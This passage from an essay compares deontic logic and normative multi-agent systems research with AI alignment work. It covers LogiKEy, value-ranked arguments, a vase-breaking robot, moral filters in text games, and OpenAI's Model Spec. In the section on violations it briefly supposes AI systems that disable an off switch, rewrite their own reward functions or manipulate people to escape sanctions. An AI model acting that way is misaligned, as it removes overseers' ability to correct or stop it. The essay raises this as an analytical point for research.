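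The advisor chooses between them by comparing the values behind each norm. In the example, legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customers' good, and health. Under what the paper calls the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The case for calling the police rests on legality, so it wins. Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains at least one value that nothing in the first ranks below. Both positions include health, the lowest value, so they tie.

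With this ranking and the democratic principle, a position that includes legality beats every rival without it, even though Liao and colleagues did not want an advisor that always puts the law above the other stakeholders. A ranking that somebody has to supply therefore settles the moral question. The arguments still help explain the decision to the family, since they show that evidence of medical use would have undermined the case for calling the police.

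### LogiKEy

A designer may also want to know what follows from a set of norms before installing it. There are many deontic logics but few programs that reason with them, and writing a theorem prover for each logic takes a lot of work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that avoids this work by translating deontic logics into classical higher-order logic, for which good provers already exist.

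The translation writes out what a formula means. For standard deontic logic (SDL), with R(w, v) for "v is an ideal alternative of w", the statement that Oφ is true in world w becomes:

- for every world v, if R(w, v), then φ is true in v

This is an ordinary statement about worlds, so a general-purpose prover such as Isabelle/HOL can work with it. The user can hide the translation and keep writing O.

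LogiKEy has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the application. If a theory gives absurd results, the designer can change the logic and rerun the same examples. One case study concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. The duty to erase is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so SDL is a poor choice for the logic layer. Another case study formalises an argument by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth.

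Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a prover may run forever without finding an answer. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often doesn't hinder experiments. It would matter more for a robot that has to act within a second than for a designer who can wait an hour.

They intend the ethical reasoner to check actions that another AI system suggests, before that system carries them out. The other system can be of any kind, including a neural network. This would suit alignment research, but the bridge they say they are building instead connects logicians and developers of theorem provers with a "formal ethics community", in which they include DEON and the seminars on normative multi-agent systems.

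### The vase and the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield came to norms through contract law. They compare a learning agent's reward function to an employment contract because neither can cover every situation. Designers and employers fail to foresee some circumstances, can't describe others precisely, and leave some out because covering them would cost too much.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even without a contract term about vases, because human contracts also have implied terms. Courts and customs supply these terms, and workers who ignore them may lose wages, their job or their reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot needs to predict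 which actions its community would punish and assign those actions a lower value.

They distinguish this from learning people's preferences, a more common approach to alignment. Unlike an individual's preference, a norm is a lasting pattern in a group. The idea is close to the interactionist view from Dagstuhl. Electronic institutions were also attempts to give software the kind of outside structure that supports human contracts.

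*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) presents an architecture for "AI alignment" and does cite this tradition, referring to Horty's work on reasons, Governatori's defeasible deontic logic and the normative supervisor for learning agents. Batzorig and colleagues describe GRACE as separating reasoning about obligations from the pursuit of the agent's goals.

### Explanations from participants

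Botti (2025), a multi-agent systems researcher, faults people now building agents on language models for renaming old concepts and overlooking decades of research, including work on normative systems, in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) agree that there is a risk of repeating earlier work, but admit that their own community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

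Both papers are about the current wave of software agents, so applying their explanations to alignment is an inference, though it fits some of the history. Contract law entered alignment research through Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and norms entered machine ethics partly through Slavkovik's work with van der Torre. In both cases someone personally brought the ideas into the field, but this does not explain why so few others did.

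Dignum and Dignum also complain that work on agentic AI concentrates on single agents and neglects the societies in which they act. A similar difference in focus is only a weak explanation for the distance between normative multi-agent systems and alignment, because the two sides overlapped. Research on normative multi-agent systems is mostly about order among many agents, while alignment and machine ethics are mostly about one agent's goals or morals. The robot with the boxes has one employer, and each agent in the text adventures plays alone. But on the normative side, BOID, the Pac-Man supervisor and the Jiminy advisor each control a single agent too, and on the alignment side, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the group's norms their main subject.

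### Written norms and learned values

Alignment researchers had a better reason to look elsewhere if they thought nobody could write the norms down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider building a community's particular norms into an AI system "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". It may be right to break the vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and harm their recovery. Defeasible deontic logic can represent an exception, and an exception to the exception, but somebody has to think of each one.

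Researchers within the tradition see the same difficulty. Alcaraz distinguishes top-down methods, which start from explicit norms, from bottom-up methods, which learn from data or trial and error. Top-down methods allow an agent's duties to be worked out but often work poorly in large, uncertain environments. Bottom-up methods work better there but don't guarantee what the system has learned. Dignum and Dignum concede that research on multi-agent systems often lacked the flexibility and scale of today's learned systems.

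Dignum and Dignum also give a reason for keeping norms explicit. A norm matters most when people decide to violate it. For example, people accept that a man whose partner is about to give birth will break the speed limit on the way to the hospital. Dignum and Dignum argue that such violations are too rare and varied for a model to learn them reliably from data. But rare cases are also a problem for written norms, because a designer can overlook them.

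The preference for neural networks over hand-written symbols is a related but partial explanation. Early machine ethicists such as Arkoudas and colleagues also wrote their rules by hand, so this preference can't explain any distance between their work and deontic logic. Using a neural network also doesn't rule out adding a symbolic supervisor. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues put a normative supervisor in front of a Pac-Man policy. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues filtered a game-playing agent's actions with a language model trained on short moral scenarios. The two designs are similar, except that the language model's judgments are learned rather than taken from rules.

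The best-supported explanation is that alignment researchers believed norms are too many and too variable to write down. They said so themselves, and researchers on norms partly agree. This belief explains why alignment researchers would not adopt a finished set of rules. It is a weaker reason for ignoring the logics' analysis of violations and conflicts, which also arise for learned norms.

### Violations and catastrophes

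Schloss Dagstuhl's description of the 2018 seminar presents enforcement by sanctions as the field's approach, but this would be an odd way to deal with an AI system that might disable its off switch. A fine requires an authority that still has power after the violation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss systems that might rewrite their own reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people to get their way, and if such a system succeeded, there might be no authority left to impose the sanction.

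This explanation of why researchers stayed apart is an inference, and it fits only part of alignment research. Most of the problems in the contracting paper are ordinary, such as a broken vase, a photo service that gives people offensive labels, or a news feed that earns clicks but annoys its readers. The systems' owners can correct these problems afterwards. For violations that nobody could tolerate, the older tradition also had regimentation, which puts a barrier in the agent's way. This works only as long as the agent can't get around the barrier, but alignment researchers face the same problem when they design an off switch.

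### Venues, money and working systems

Geography and funding may also be reasons, though this too is an inference. Of the 33 participants in the 2018 seminar, 25 worked in Europe and only three in the United States. One participant came from a company, IBM. The LogiKEy researchers had grants from the European Union and the Volkswagen Foundation. Hendrycks and colleagues had funding from the US National Science Foundation, Amazon and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports research on AI risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worked at two Californian universities, and Hadfield-Menell was also at OpenAI.

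The researchers did sometimes meet, but sharing a conference was evidently not enough for alignment research to take much from this tradition. The Jiminy paper and the contracting paper both appeared in the proceedings of a 2019 conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu, which Gillian Hadfield co-edited with two others. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites the Jiminy paper, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the contracting paper. Two years after the conference, Hendrycks and colleagues also named their games after Jiminy Cricket, but did not cite the Jiminy paper.

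The shortage of deployed normative systems is a weak explanation for the missing citations, because alignment researchers borrowed ideas from the theory of incomplete contracts and Justinian's *Institutes*, neither of which came with software. The shortage probably didn't help, though, since an engineer looking for a tool would have found few to try.

### What the separation may have cost

The strongest argument that machine ethics and alignment research lost something by taking little from this tradition starts with the moral filter. In the games, the agent scores each possible action by its expected usefulness, and the filter subtracts 10 from the score of every action it classifies as immoral. This works well when a decent action is available. But if the agent can only trespass, which it scores at 2, or commit murder, which it scores at 5, the filter lowers the scores to −8 and −5, and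 murder still scores higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues had the information to avoid this. They label immoral acts in the games with three degrees of seriousness, from trespassing at the lowest to murder at the highest. But their main filter checks only whether an act is immoral. They also mention that agents sometimes cannot avoid an immoral act. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider choosing the lesser evil in such cases one of the two main challenges of making decisions under norms, and their method would give murder a larger weight than trespassing. Deontic logicians had known about the problem since the paradox of the gentle murderer.

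The games' score doesn't account for repair either. It adds up the harm an agent does to others, so an agent that steals something and then gives it back scores as badly as one that keeps it. Similarly, the robot may learn from a predicted punishment to avoid the vase, but not whether to sweep up the pieces, report the damage or carry on with the boxes if it breaks the vase anyway. A contrary-to-duty rule would specify which of these it should do.

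The logics start from a description of the situation that somebody or something else has to supply. Broersen listed among BOID's assumptions that the statements in its rules can "somehow" be connected to the agent's surroundings, and separately listed language, interpretation and the learning of concepts as things BOID left out. In the smart home, a short list of rules is enough to find the conflict, but only given the premises that the smoke is marijuana, that the smoker is a minor and that the purpose is recreational.

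The text adventures give a rough idea of how much this matters. The table shows averages over 25 games. The perfect filter uses the researchers' labels as its verdicts.

| Agent | Immorality score | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language model as filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned filter cut immorality by 39%. Replacing its judgments with the correct labels removed almost all the rest, without any logic of obligation. Most of the remaining immorality therefore came from misjudging single actions, and better reasoning from norms to duties would not have prevented it. Each label combines a description of the act with a moral verdict, so the results don't show which of the two the language model got wrong. An alignment researcher in 2021 could reasonably have decided to work first on how models judge single actions.

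Language models have improved greatly since then, which weakens this argument. A model that can recognise a minor, a medical purpose or a sacred vase could supply the facts that a deontic logic needs. But the same model may be able to work out the duties without a separate logic. A logic would then be most useful to people who need proof that a conclusion follows from the rules, as an auditor or a court might.

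In 2020 Broersen told deontic logicians that they could not leave ethical agents "to the deep learning people", who he said lacked the tools, but he also asked whether deontic logicians had them. One of his doubts was that a logic presupposes an ethical theory. He classed dynamic deontic logic and deontic stit logic as consequentialist, because they judge actions by their results, and input/output logic as a form of rule consequentialism. A machine ethicist who rejected both theories would have had reason to be wary of these logics.

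### Written rules for language models

AI companies have since begun to write norms down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework" for how its models should behave. "Formal" here means official, since the Spec is written in ordinary English. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This is the problem of the incomplete contract again, and OpenAI addresses it by combining written rules with learned judgment.

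Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had no bibliography, so a missing reference to deontic logic would be weak evidence of neglect. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The Spec also contains defaults, including one on following relevant social norms. Ranked authorities and rules with exceptions are central to defeasible deontic logic and constrained input/output logic, but both ideas are much older than these logics, so OpenAI need not have taken them from logicians or reinvented them.

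What the logicians can add is a warning that a ranking of authorities does not settle every conflict. Take three invented instructions with the same structure as the orders of the cardinal, the bishop and the priest:

- **OpenAI:** If the answer is in Welsh, do not include a safety notice, because nobody has checked the translation.
- **The developer:** Include a safety notice.
- **The user:** Answer in Welsh.

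Any two of these are compatible, but not all three. Constrained input/output logic drops the user's request, so the answer includes the notice and should be in a language other than Welsh. BOID's loop goes wrong here as it did with drinking and driving. OpenAI's instruction does not apply at first, because the language is still undecided, so the loop adds the notice and then the Welsh. Both methods use the same ranking, but BOID's breaks the highest authority's rule.

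A capable model would probably see the difficulty and answer in English. The example is still useful for testing a written chain of command, because easy examples don't show what the rules mean in hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects, however, that in many of its new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. The deontic logic literature has many examples of such conflicts.
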